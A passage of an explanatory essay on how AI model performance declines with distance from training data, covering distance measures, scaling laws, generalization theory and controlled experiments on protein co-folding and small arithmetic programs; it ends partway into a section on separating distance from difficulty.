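# How the performance of AI models falls with distance from their training data, and whether scale removes the fall

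## What the curve plots, and how distance from training data is measured

Machine learning means fitting a mathematical function, the model, to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The model contains numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The trained model usually works well on inputs like the examples and less well on unfamiliar ones. Researchers disagree about how steep that decline is and whether larger models and more computation remove it.

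Biochemistry shows the decline unusually clearly. Co-folding models predict the shape that a protein takes together with a ligand, a small molecule (often a drug) that binds to it. They learn from a public archive of experimental structures, so anyone can check what they were trained on. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models on 2,600 protein–ligand systems released after the models' training data ended in September 2021. For each system, they found the closest match in the training data and scored its similarity from 0 to 100. The score multiplies the share of the binding pocket that the two structures have in common by how far their ligands overlap in position and chemical features. A training structure with 90 percent of the pocket in common and 50 percent ligand overlap would score 45. They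 counted a prediction as successful if it put the ligand within 2 ångströms of its true position and reproduced its contacts with the protein.

The models' success rate falls as that score falls. A blog post on the result, *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, describes the decline as almost linear, with success dropping from published rates of 80 to 90 percent once similarity falls below about 80. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports that AlphaFold3, the best known of the four models, succeeded on 28.9 percent of 90 ligands with similarity scores under 20.

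The curve plots a model's performance on the vertical axis against distance from its training data on the horizontal axis, and performance falls as distance grows. Both axes need more care than they usually get.

### Loss, distribution and support

The vertical axis can show a success rate or a loss, which measures prediction error. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) by assigning a probability to every possible token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Training lowers the average loss. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) defines a model's loss on a distribution as the expected penalty over examples from that distribution, so a model has one loss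 on its training distribution and a different loss on any other.

The training distribution is the set of possible inputs that training examples are drawn from, together with how often each occurs. Its support is the set of inputs that can occur at all, however rarely. Suppose a collection of training photos is 95 percent dogs and 5 percent foxes. A test set of half dogs and half foxes changes the frequencies but stays within the support, while a test set of whales is outside it. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) formally defines this distinction, and calls success in the first case density generalization and success in the second support generalization. The boundary of the support is unclear for real text, because a sentence missing from a finite corpus might still have been possible.

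"Out of distribution" is a loose term. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies it whenever the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers differs at all between training and test. Taken literally, that includes a rise in the share of foxes from 5 percent to 6. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal criticize defining the term as any difference between distributions, and distinguish four kinds of data that the term is used for. A graded definition works best for plotting a curve, with an input counting as further out of distribution the less often the training distribution would produce it, and furthest out if it would never produce it.

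Measures of distance between inputs also can't detect a change in the correct answer to the same input. For example, an election can change the answer to "Who is the prime minister?" without changing the question. The survey uses the term covariate shift only for cases where the inputs change and the correct answer for each input stays the same.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as models, data or computation grow. For language models a standard version, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, is

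L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss on new text from the training distribution, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text can often continue in several ways, and no predictor can remove that uncertainty. The term A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for finite data. Researchers get A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to many training runs. The exponents α and β determine how fast the penalties shrink as N and D grow. If β is 0.3, ten times the data halves the data penalty. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, grows roughly in proportion to N times D.

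This formula has no term for distance. L is an average over the training distribution, and common inputs dominate that average, so the law mostly describes the height of the curve near the training data.

### Ways of measuring distance

The most direct measure is the distance from a new input to its nearest training example. Comparing raw inputs works poorly, because shifting a photo sideways by one pixel changes nearly every pixel value. Researchers therefore usually convert each input into a list of numbers, its features, chosen so that similar inputs get similar lists. The choice of features decides what counts as near. Voigt and colleagues built two feature spaces for short arithmetic programs. The behavioural space compares the graphs that the programs draw, after rescaling, so x and x + x are at distance zero. The structural space compares the tree structure of the code, where those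 two programs differ. Swapping one sine for an exponential in a long program leaves most of the tree intact but can change the graph completely. When Voigt and colleagues tested models outside the training region, success fell by about 30 percent in the structural space and not at all in the behavioural one.

The choice of distance measure matters in other fields too. For predicting which immune receptors bind which targets, an earlier benchmark had found no correlation between performance and average edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one sequence into another. Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2026) instead combined distances on the receptor and on its target, giving more weight to the parts where a small difference signals real novelty. Performance then fell with distance across ten models, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.92 in strength. A poorly chosen measure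 can even reverse the slope. *SigmaDock* (2025) notes that AlphaFold3's reported accuracy on one standard test set falls as protein sequence similarity rises.

The distance from an input to its nearest neighbour also depends on how much data there is, since adding examples can only bring the nearest one closer. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) tracked nearest neighbours in samples of 10,000 to 100 million web documents. The power laws that held for moderately sized corpora stopped holding in large ones, and they failed at smaller sizes for machine-written corpora, which vary less in meaning.

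A researcher can also measure distance by counting how often a word, phrase or concept occurs in the corpus, which takes less computation than finding the closest example. A famous capital city may appear millions of times and a village twice. In the co-folding study, Škrinjar and colleagues counted how often close analogues of each test ligand occurred anywhere in the training data. Ligands with more than a hundred analogues accounted for most of the successes at low similarity, and removing them made the curve straighter. So frequency can help a model succeed on an input that looks remote by another measure.

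Counts of exact strings miss paraphrases, which share few strings with the original. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) trained a language model on reworded versions of test questions. On one benchmark of reasoning puzzles, the gain was statistically equivalent to the gain from training on the questions themselves. The study also searched the model's original training corpus, and its abstract reports reworded versions of 76 percent of one set of programming problems and all of another. Counting exact strings would place those problems much further from the training data than they are.

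Perplexity uses the model itself as the measuring instrument. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) )

which is the exponential of the average loss. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as though it had faced four equally likely options each time. If a typo cuts the third probability to 1/2048 and leaves the others alone, the perplexity rises to 16. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used this to grade statements that they had pushed away from ordinary text with typos, odd word order or translation. They checked the proxy on OLMo, a model family with public training data, and found that perplexity tracked how often the statements' phrases occurred there.

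Perplexity is still a proxy for distance from the training data. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) lists as false the belief that a fitted model must assign lower probability to out-of-distribution data. For example, if a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, yet that sequence occurs about once in 38,000 attempts. Similarly, text that repeats one word can have low perplexity and be quite unlike anything in the corpus. A stronger model also usually assigns lower perplexity to the same sentence, so the sentence's position on the horizontal axis changes with the model, which complicates comparisons across scale.

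Semantic rank orders material by closeness in meaning to a chosen topic and uses the position in the list as the distance. *RippleBench* (2025) does this to study how far the damage spreads when engineers delete a topic from a model's knowledge, so it measures distance from the deleted topic, not from the training data. The same rank can mean different distances in different subjects, a caveat in the paper that applies to any ranking. In a crowded subject like influenza, the 400th item may still be closely related, while for the Hadza people of Tanzania the 50th may already be drifting off topic.

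Problem size is the easiest measure of distance to control. If a model is trained on sums with up to five digits and tested on sums with ten, the distance is clear. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) trained a model on chain-following problems that needed at most four reasoning steps and tested it on problems that needed up to eleven. The model generalized to the longer problems, so a large distance on this axis does not guarantee failure. Studies also need to specify what they mean by "length". *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) holds the total length of the input fixed and varies only the number of tokens between an item and the place where the model must recall it.

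These measures do not always agree. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) compared two large text corpora with a range of benchmarks. Similarity correlated with performance on multilingual datasets, but on the other benchmarks the similarity measures correlated neither with accuracy nor with one another. A falloff found with one measure should therefore not be assumed to hold for others without testing them.

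### Is almost everything outside the training data?

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, raise a more basic objection. They count a new input as interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the training points, the region that a rubber band would enclose if the points were pins in a board, and as extrapolation otherwise. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, they cite a theorem that the chance of landing inside the hull goes to zero as d grows, unless the number of training points exceeds 2^(d/2)/d. At 100 dimensions that threshold is about 11 trillion points, and even a small colour photo has thousands of dimensions. Learned features do not help much. When the hull was computed from ten features of a trained image network, 90 percent of test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, fell inside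 it, but with thirty features only 1 percent did.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) pointed out that high-dimensional data demand extrapolation even when training and test examples share a distribution. Image models correctly classify most inputs that require this extrapolation, so being outside the training data in this sense does not seem to predict whether a model will fail.

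This is right about the hull, but the hull is a poor measure of distance. If training points lie around a circle, their hull is a polygon, and any new point on the circle between two of them falls outside it, even if it is very close to both. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) compared hull membership with distance to the nearest training example, using small image classifiers. A second network compressed the classifiers' internal activity. Eight numbers per image, sometimes four, were enough to preserve their accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly every test image lay inside the hull. With sixteen numbers about half did, which allowed a direct comparison. Distance to the nearest training example predicted errors, but hull membership did not do so reliably. Images inside the hull but far from any example were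 more error-prone, while those just outside it but close to an example were usually classified correctly.

For some distance measures, the simplest networks on the harder photo dataset did not follow the pattern, but those networks performed poorly anyway. The experiment also used small models and old datasets, so it cannot settle how language models behave. It does show that the objection rules out one candidate for the horizontal axis but not the nearest-neighbour measure.

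### Is "out of distribution" only a name for failure?

The other objection is that people use "out of distribution" to explain results after the fact. When a chatbot fails at a problem, they conclude that the problem was out of distribution, and when it succeeds at an equally strange one, they conclude that the problem only recombined familiar material. Used this way, the idea explains nothing, because no result could count against it. The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard's claim that language models cannot extrapolate beyond their training distribution faces this objection unless it comes with an independent test of what lies outside that distribution.

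*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) proposes a definition of "out of distribution" with the same circularity, based on how well trained models perform on a sample. The paper reasonably notes that, for a photo of a runway, it is unclear whether to compare it with the training photos or with every feasible view on approach. The definition may be useful to an engineer deciding whether to trust an output, but it is useless for studying a falloff because it makes "performance falls out of distribution" true by definition.

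When distance is defined independently of a model's errors, its link to failure has to be measured, and it can be weak. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) simulated a perfect detector of out-of-distribution images and used it to guard two kinds of image classifier across 27 out-of-distribution datasets. In most cases the detector missed more than 7 percent of the classifier's errors, because those errors occurred on in-distribution images. It also rejected many correct predictions.

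To answer the objection, researchers can fix the distance first and then predict performance. Zheng and colleagues fitted a curve of performance against distance on one set of immune-receptor data, then used it to forecast scores on new datasets without looking at the answers. For T-cell receptors, 90 such forecasts were off by an average of 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. For B-cell receptors, the average error was 0.070 and the forecasts correlated only weakly with the true scores, which they attribute to the narrow range of those scores. Their method uses more than distance, but without the distance term, the errors on the nearest data were nearly five times as large.

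The co-folding curve meets a weaker version of this standard. Its similarity score does not depend on whether the model succeeded, so it is not circular. But Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* that computing the score requires the true position of the ligand, which nobody has for a new drug candidate. Distance from the training data does help predict where a model will fail, but across seven models they found that agreement among 25 repeated predictions was a better predictor of success than any of the three similarity measures they tried, including the one behind the curve.

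The standard is even harder to meet for most commercial language models because their developers keep the training data private. Outsiders cannot compute a nearest neighbour or a count, so they have to use proxies.

### Slope, change of slope, and the limit

Haller and colleagues test whether a given model's performance changes as wording becomes less familiar, with the model's size and training data fixed. They fit a straight line to performance against average perplexity and measure its slope. A flat line would mean that unfamiliar wording does not hurt performance.

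Whether scale appears to change the slope can depend on the vertical axis. Suppose a small model scores 80 percent on near inputs and 40 percent on far ones, and a larger model scores 90 and 50. In percentages, scale has raised the curve, but the gap is still 40 points. Differences between percentages are compressed near the top, so Miller and colleagues plot accuracy using the probit transform, which converts each percentage to the matching position on a bell curve. On that scale, the gap grows from 1.09 for the small model to 1.28 for the larger one.

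The horizontal axis can also mislead, because adding training data can move test cases closer to the training set and raise a model's average score without changing its curve. Boltz-2, a successor to one of the co-folding models, was trained on more than 25,000 additional structures. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the extra data moved more test cases into the high-similarity range but did not seem to help with the unfamiliar ones.

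If computation is unlimited but data are not, N in the scaling law can grow without end, which removes A/N^α and leaves E + B/D^β. Adding parameters doesn't reduce B/D^β as long as D stays fixed. We can't tell from the formula whether a cleverer use of computation could shrink that term. We also can't tell how much of the remaining error falls on inputs far from the data, because L is an average over the training distribution.

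## Why theory predicts that performance falls with distance

Training examples can help a model predict the answer for a new input only if the correct answers for different inputs are related. The simplest useful assumption is that similar inputs have similar answers, and it directly implies that performance falls with distance from the training data.

### Copying the nearest example

Suppose the correct answer changes by at most K for each unit of distance between inputs. A very simple learner handles a new input x by finding the nearest training example, x₁, and copying its answer. If f is the true function and r is the distance from x to x₁, then

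|f(x) − f(x₁)| ≤ K · r

For example, suppose the height of the ground changes by at most 100 metres per kilometre. If we estimate the height of a place by copying the height of a survey point half a kilometre away, the error is at most 50 metres. If the survey point is three kilometres away, the error is at most 300 metres.

No learner can improve on this limit in the worst case. Suppose every survey point is at height zero and the nearest one to x is at distance r. The ground at x could be a peak of height K·r or a pit of depth K·r, and both landscapes fit every measurement without exceeding the maximum slope K. Any estimate of the height at x is off by at least K·r in one of them. Extra computation doesn't help, because the two landscapes produce identical data.

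Extra data can help by bringing the nearest example closer. If D examples are spread evenly through a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the cube can be divided into D equal cells with about one example in each. Each cell has volume 1/D, so its sides have length D^(−1/d), and a new input is typically about that far from its nearest example. Halving the distance therefore takes 2^d times as many examples, which is twice as many on a line, four times as many on a flat surface, and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions.

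A photo of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 dimensions, so the multiplier would have 925 digits. Image classifiers need less data than that, partly because only the directions in which the data really vary count towards d. If the photos lie on a curved surface with eight dimensions, halving the distance takes 256 times as much data. Bonnasse-Gahot found that eight numbers per image preserved a classifier's accuracy, which suggests that the effective dimension can be this small.

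More data shortens the typical distance but does not change K, so the error limit at any given distance stays the same. If a new input lies a distance g outside the support of the training distribution, no amount of data from that distribution will include an example closer than g, so the worst-case error never drops below K·g.

Real labels also contain noise. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, analyse a learner that averages the labels of the k nearest examples instead of copying the label of one. Their limit on its error has one term for label noise and another for the average distance to those examples. A larger k reduces the effect of noise but brings in examples from further away.

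### Uncertainty in a Gaussian process

The nearest-neighbour limit describes a worst case, which may be rare. Gaussian process regression gives an average instead, by starting from a probability distribution over possible functions, called the prior. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, explain the method in the chapter *Regression*. In a typical prior, the function's value at each input has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the values at two inputs x and x′ have covariance

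k(x, x′) = σ² · exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

Nearby values are therefore strongly correlated and distant ones hardly at all. The length-scale ℓ is roughly how far one must move before the function can change much. Combining the prior with the training examples gives a prediction and an error bar at every new input. With a single noise-free example of value y at distance r, the general formulas reduce to

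prediction = y · exp(−r² / 2ℓ²)

variance = σ² · (1 − exp(−r² / ℓ²))

If y = 2 and both σ and ℓ are 1, the results are:

| Distance from the example | Prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

At a distance of 3, the example has almost no influence on the prediction, which has returned to the prior. The uncertainty levels off there, whereas the nearest-neighbour limit keeps rising linearly.

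The variance depends on where the training inputs are but not on the answers observed there. If the true function was drawn from the prior, the variance equals the average squared error, so the theory predicts an actual fall in accuracy and not just a limit on how large the errors can be.

But this fall follows from the covariance formula, which a person chose. At a distance of 1, the standard deviation is 0.32 if the length scale ℓ is 3 and 1.00 if ℓ is 0.3. A different kind of prior can also change the shape of the curve. In Bayesian linear regression, for instance, uncertainty keeps growing as the input gets larger.

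### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems cover the case where nothing relates the answers at different inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of someone who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Any method of prediction makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average, including one that always predicts the opposite of what happened before.

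In another of their examples, each bowl has three yes-or-no features, so there are eight kinds of bowl. A learner that has seen six kinds must label the other two, which can be labeled in four ways. Averaged over those four labelings, every learner again has an error rate of one half. A new bowl that differs from a familiar one in a single feature is as unpredictable as one that differs in all three. Under this average, performance drops to chance as soon as an input is new and stays there at every distance. Performance falls gradually with distance only if neighbouring inputs tend to have related answers.

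David Wolpert, who developed the no-free-lunch theorems, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving every possible world the same probability amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because past observations then carry no information about new cases. They accept the narrower conclusion that no method based on data alone works in every possible world. Every such method needs an inductive bias, which is a preference for some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

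*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the theorems may restrict practice very little. It measures the complexity of a dataset by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. For almost all possible datasets, that program is about as long as the data, but the paper argues that such datasets are extremely uncommon in practice and that real problems share structure that suits the biases of neural networks. Even if this empirical claim is true, a network might capture the structure well near its training data and poorly elsewhere.

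### When the whole distribution changes

Often the question is about a new population of inputs and not a single one. For example, a company might train a spam filter on one group's email and then use it for a new customer. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call the training population the source and the new one the target. For a classifier h chosen from a fixed class of possible classifiers, they prove that

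ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · Δ(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the classifier's error rates on the source and the target. The divergence Δ(S, T) measures how different the two populations are for classifiers in this class. Two of these classifiers may disagree more often on inputs from one population than on inputs from the other, and half of Δ is the largest such difference in disagreement rate for any pair. The term λ is the sum of the source and target error rates of h*, the classifier for which that sum is smallest.

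The proof starts from the fact that h makes a mistake on the target only where h* is also mistaken or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½Δ. On the source, they disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

Suppose the filter's source error is 5 percent, half the divergence is 30 percentage points, and λ is 2 percent. The bound then limits target error to 37 percent. The actual error could be 5 percent, or 1 percent if the new customer's spam is unusually obvious. An upper bound leaves room for a fall in performance but does not prove that one will happen. A filter that had learned a perfect rule would make no errors on either population, however large the divergence.

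An engineer can roughly estimate the divergence without target labels by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, but estimating λ requires those labels. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both populations, and training on the source alone is unlikely to produce one that does well on the target.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but each input keeps its correct answer, is not enough to guarantee success on the target. No algorithm that lacks target labels has such a guarantee unless the training and target inputs have similar distributions and some classifier does well on both. The paper also examines the common remedy of giving more weight to training examples that resemble the target. This reweighting can greatly improve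 the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even when both tasks give the learner exactly the same inputs.

Stronger assumptions about the function can extend the guarantee. *Into the danger zone* (2026) studies holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their exact values in one small region determine their values throughout any connected region around it where they remain holomorphic. The paper derives error rates for learning these functions, and the rates depend on where test inputs can fall but not on how often each occurs. The smoothness of the function determines how far the test region can extend.

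### How thinly the data cover the target

Between full coverage and none, there are many cases in which the training data include the target region but rarely sample it. Kpotufe and Martinet measure this with a number γ, the transfer exponent. Draw a ball of radius r around a typical target input, with r expressed as a fraction of the size of the whole input space. Let P be the share of training inputs that fall in the ball, and Q the share of target inputs. Then γ is the smallest number for which some positive constant C satisfies

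P(ball) ≥ C · Q(ball) · r^γ

at every radius, for essentially all target inputs. A large γ means that training data become scarce much faster than target data as the ball shrinks.

In the dog-and-fox photo collection, raising the share of foxes from 5 percent to 50 percent makes them ten times as frequent but leaves γ at 0. The shift increases errors by a constant factor, but extra data still reduce them at the usual rate. If the density of training data falls smoothly to zero at a point in the target region, γ is positive. For whales, which lie outside the support of the training data, γ is infinite.

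Kpotufe and Martinet derive how fast excess error, the error beyond what label noise makes unavoidable, shrinks as the number of training examples n grows. With one input dimension and moderate smoothness and noise (both exponents equal to 1), it shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(3+γ)). Halving it takes about 2.8 times the data when γ is 0, 4 times when γ is 1, and 8 times when γ is 3, so extra training data help less as γ grows.

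This result includes a lower bound that matches its upper bound up to constant factors, unlike the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. Even a learner that knows both input distributions exactly cannot achieve a faster rate on the hardest problems in the class, though a particular problem may be much easier.

The same mathematics implies that at γ = 3, with the other settings unchanged, n source examples contribute about as much as √n target examples. Ignoring constants, a million labelled source examples then contribute about as much as a thousand target examples.

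### What neural networks do far from their data

These results apply to learners in general, but some behavior is specific to neural networks. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero if it is negative. A network of such units computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces joined together. If an input keeps moving in one direction, it eventually reaches the last piece, and from there the function continues in a straight line.

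Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied how soon this happens. For an idealized network with two layers and unlimited width, they proved that the slope of the output along any direction from the origin approaches a constant, with an error inversely proportional to the distance. In their experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions almost perfectly (R² above 0.99) as soon as the inputs left the training range.

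For a curved function, this produces a growing error. Suppose a network learns x² on the range from −3 to 3 and continues with the correct value and slope at the edge. Beyond 3 it follows the line 6x − 9, and the error is

x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)²

which is the square of the distance from the training range. At x = 10 the network outputs 51 when the answer is 100. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) trained ReLU networks on this function and range with different numbers of examples. More examples shifted the creases inside the range, which improved the fit there, but the continuation outside remained a straight line.

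If the true function is linear, continuing in a straight line is exactly right. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealized network recovers a linear function everywhere, given enough examples that cover every direction from the origin. Coverage matters because the network's output can bend differently in directions missing from the training data. When Xu and colleagues restricted some input dimensions of the training data to values of one sign, or held one fixed, networks extrapolated even linear functions badly. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) uses another branch of theory to make the related prediction that extrapolation fails along feature directions the training data did not cover.

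Networks with other units extrapolate differently. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved that the output of a network of tanh units, which level off for large inputs, approaches a constant as the input moves away from the origin in any direction. This result and their corresponding one for ReLU networks hold for any finite depth and width, so a larger network of either kind still can't follow a periodic function indefinitely.

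With complex inputs such as photos and text, networks often drift towards a constant for a different reason. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues compared network outputs with the best constant guess, the single answer that would minimize training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier trained on 95 percent dogs and 5 percent foxes, the best constant guess gives every photo a 95 percent chance of being a dog and a 5 percent chance of being a fox. They measured the novelty of each test set by how easily a simple classifier could distinguish it from the training data. Across eight datasets, outputs moved closer to the constant guess as novelty increased.

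They traced the effect to the network's internal signals. During training, the weights in each layer become aligned with the patterns that familiar inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so their signals shrink from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's biases, which are fixed numbers added regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, the biases combined to give nearly the best constant guess. This tendency resembles a Gaussian process returning to its prior, but it did not hold for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause mistakes.

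Straight-line growth and drift towards a constant involve different kinds of distance. Xu and colleagues moved inputs further out along a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues rotated images, added noise or switched to another style, which changes the pattern of an input more than its overall size. A straight line can be wrong by any amount, while a classifier that reverts to the constant guess does about as well as one that ignores its input. With ten equally common classes, that means a loss of 2.30.

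### When the learner has found the rule

Performance need not fall if a model has learned the rule that generates the answers. The sine function is a good test because it repeats every 2π. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units to predict sin(x) for x between −π and π. The network's average error there was 0.3 percent of the function's average size. On the next full cycle, from π to 3π, the error was 155.9 percent, which is worse than answering zero every time.

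They then gave an identical network sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs in place of x. Its error was 0.3 percent on both ranges. The new inputs place every x on a circle, where x = 2π + 1 is the same point as x = 1. An input that was far from the data on the number line is now at distance zero from the training range, so distance cannot lower performance. This is an easy version of the test, since one of the two inputs is already the answer.

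The benefit depends on the built-in rule being true. One ninth-degree polynomial stays within about 1 percent of the sine throughout the training range, but at 3π it is roughly 796, while the sine is 0. If that polynomial had been the true function, the periodic network's error on the second cycle would have been 99.8 percent, and its performance on the training range would have shown almost no sign of this.

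More measurements from the same range help only to a point. Suppose two candidate functions typically differ by 0.01 within the range and each measurement has noise of 0.5. A limit that Aguilar and colleagues prove then implies that no test based on 100 measurements can be more than 54 percent reliable both when the first function is the true one and when the second is. With 10,000 measurements, the limit rises to 84 percent. But no number of measurements within the range can distinguish functions that match exactly there, such as the sine and a function that follows it up to π and then stays at zero. Measurements just beyond the range are much more informative. For example, the gap between the sine and the polynomial grows from 0.007 at π to nearly 0.1 at x = 4.

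The preference for repetition can also come from earlier training. Aguilar and colleagues tested TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, without giving it any periodic inputs. It continued the sine wave with an error of 8.9 percent. When they gave it data from the polynomial instead, it still produced something close to a sine wave.

Ziyin and colleagues built a weaker preference into the network. Their Snake unit computes x + sin²(x), which rises with a regular ripple. They proved that a wide enough network of Snake units can approximate any well-behaved periodic function over the whole number line. In their experiment, such a network learned the sine's frequency from a limited range and continued the wave beyond it, though the height was slightly wrong. However, training does not always find suitable parameters. In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022), training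 often pushed the frequency of Snake networks to its maximum and missed the correct solution.

Performance still falls with distance when a model learns a rule that is only nearly right. Suppose a model learns sin(1.01x) instead of sin(x). The two curves are hard to tell apart over the first cycle, but after 50 cycles they are exactly out of step, and the model predicts a trough where there should be a peak.

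Many problems, such as finding the shortest route across a road network, have no simple formula but combine familiar parts in new ways. An algorithm can find the shortest distance from the start to a town by adding each neighbour's shortest distance from the start to the length of the connecting road, then taking the smallest sum. A graph neural network applies one learned step at every town and repeats it. If its designer builds in taking the smallest value, the learned part only has to add two numbers. Addition is linear, so a ReLU network can extrapolate it. Xu and colleagues found that networks designed this way predicted well on graphs with sizes, structures and edge lengths absent from training.

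Both the built-in structure and the learned part have to suit the task. Aguilar and colleagues also tested the function x², which becomes a straight line when both the input and the output are converted to logarithms. They trained models on noisy data with x between 1 and 2 and tested them with x between 2 and 10. A straight line fitted to the converted data had an error of 3.2 percent, while a neural network trained on the same data had an error of 83.3 percent because nothing made it continue the line beyond the training range.

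## Experiments in which the whole training set is known

If theory is right, performance should fall with distance unless a model has learned the rule behind its data. This is hard to check with commercial language models because outsiders can only guess how far a question lies from the training data. Some researchers therefore generate the data themselves and train a model from scratch. They can then compute the distance from any test case to its nearest training example and choose exactly what to leave out of the training set.

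### Seven million small programs

Voigt and colleagues did this with short arithmetic programs. Each program takes one number, x, and applies up to six operations, chosen from the four basic arithmetic operations and five functions such as sine and square root. They enumerated all such programs and discarded duplicates and those with too few valid outputs, which left about 7 million. In each task, a model receives 1,000 input-output pairs from a hidden program and must write code that reproduces all of them. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on a million programs and tested them on 1,000 others. Their main score, pass@1, is the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt.

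To create a region outside the support, the researchers drew a boundary in each feature space around the 80 percent of programs closest to its centre. They trained the models only on programs inside this boundary. In the structural space, pass@1 was 18.8 percent for new programs inside the boundary and 13.0 percent for those outside. In the behavioural space, it was 13.1 percent on both sides. A model could therefore produce a graph unlike any in its training data, as long as the code for it had a familiar structure.

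With ten attempts per task instead of one, models scored higher but still did worse on structurally unfamiliar programs. They solved 41.6 percent of the familiar programs and 30.5 percent of the unfamiliar ones, a relative loss of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for one attempt.

In a separate experiment, Voigt and colleagues kept the support the same and changed only how often different kinds of program appeared. One training set varied widely in behaviour, another in structure, and a third in both. The table shows pass@1 in percent.

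| Training set varied in | Tested on varied behaviours | Tested on varied structures | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 30.5 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| Structure | 13.2 | 18.4 | 15.5 |
| Both | 18.9 | 19.5 | 19.3 |

The model trained on varied behaviours had the highest score in the table, but its score was two thirds lower on the other tests. The model trained on both kinds of variety scored about the same on every test.

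Voigt and colleagues also found that when the test distribution differed from the training distribution, the programs that models solved were closer on average to their nearest training example than those they failed on. When a test set varied in both ways, nearly every program had a close neighbour in the training set, and distance no longer separated successes from failures. The first result fits the idea that models interpolate between familiar programs, but it could also arise if simple programs are easier to write and have more close neighbours.

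Larger models did better in every condition. Multiplying the training compute by a given factor added a roughly constant number of percentage points to the score. In the behavioural space, scores inside and outside the boundary rose together, while in the structural space the gap between them widened. A gap in percentage points can widen even when the relative loss is constant, so this doesn't necessarily mean that scale makes the falloff worse. If the outside score is always 70 percent of the inside score, a model that improves from 10 to 20 percent inside will improve from 7 to 14 percent outside, and the gap will grow from 3 points to 6. Voigt and colleagues increased compute by adding layers to the network, so their results apply to larger models, not to larger or more varied training sets.

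The models were small, with two to eight layers, and one-variable arithmetic is far simpler than ordinary software. They also had to write each program directly, without working through intermediate steps. Voigt and colleagues list this as a limitation because current code-writing systems rely on such steps.

### Separating distance from difficulty

Unfamiliar inputs are often harder as well. For example, programs outside the structural boundary can be longer than those inside, and a long program may be difficult to find even for a model trained on similar ones. One way researchers can separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty is to retrain the model on the distant inputs and see whether performance recovers.

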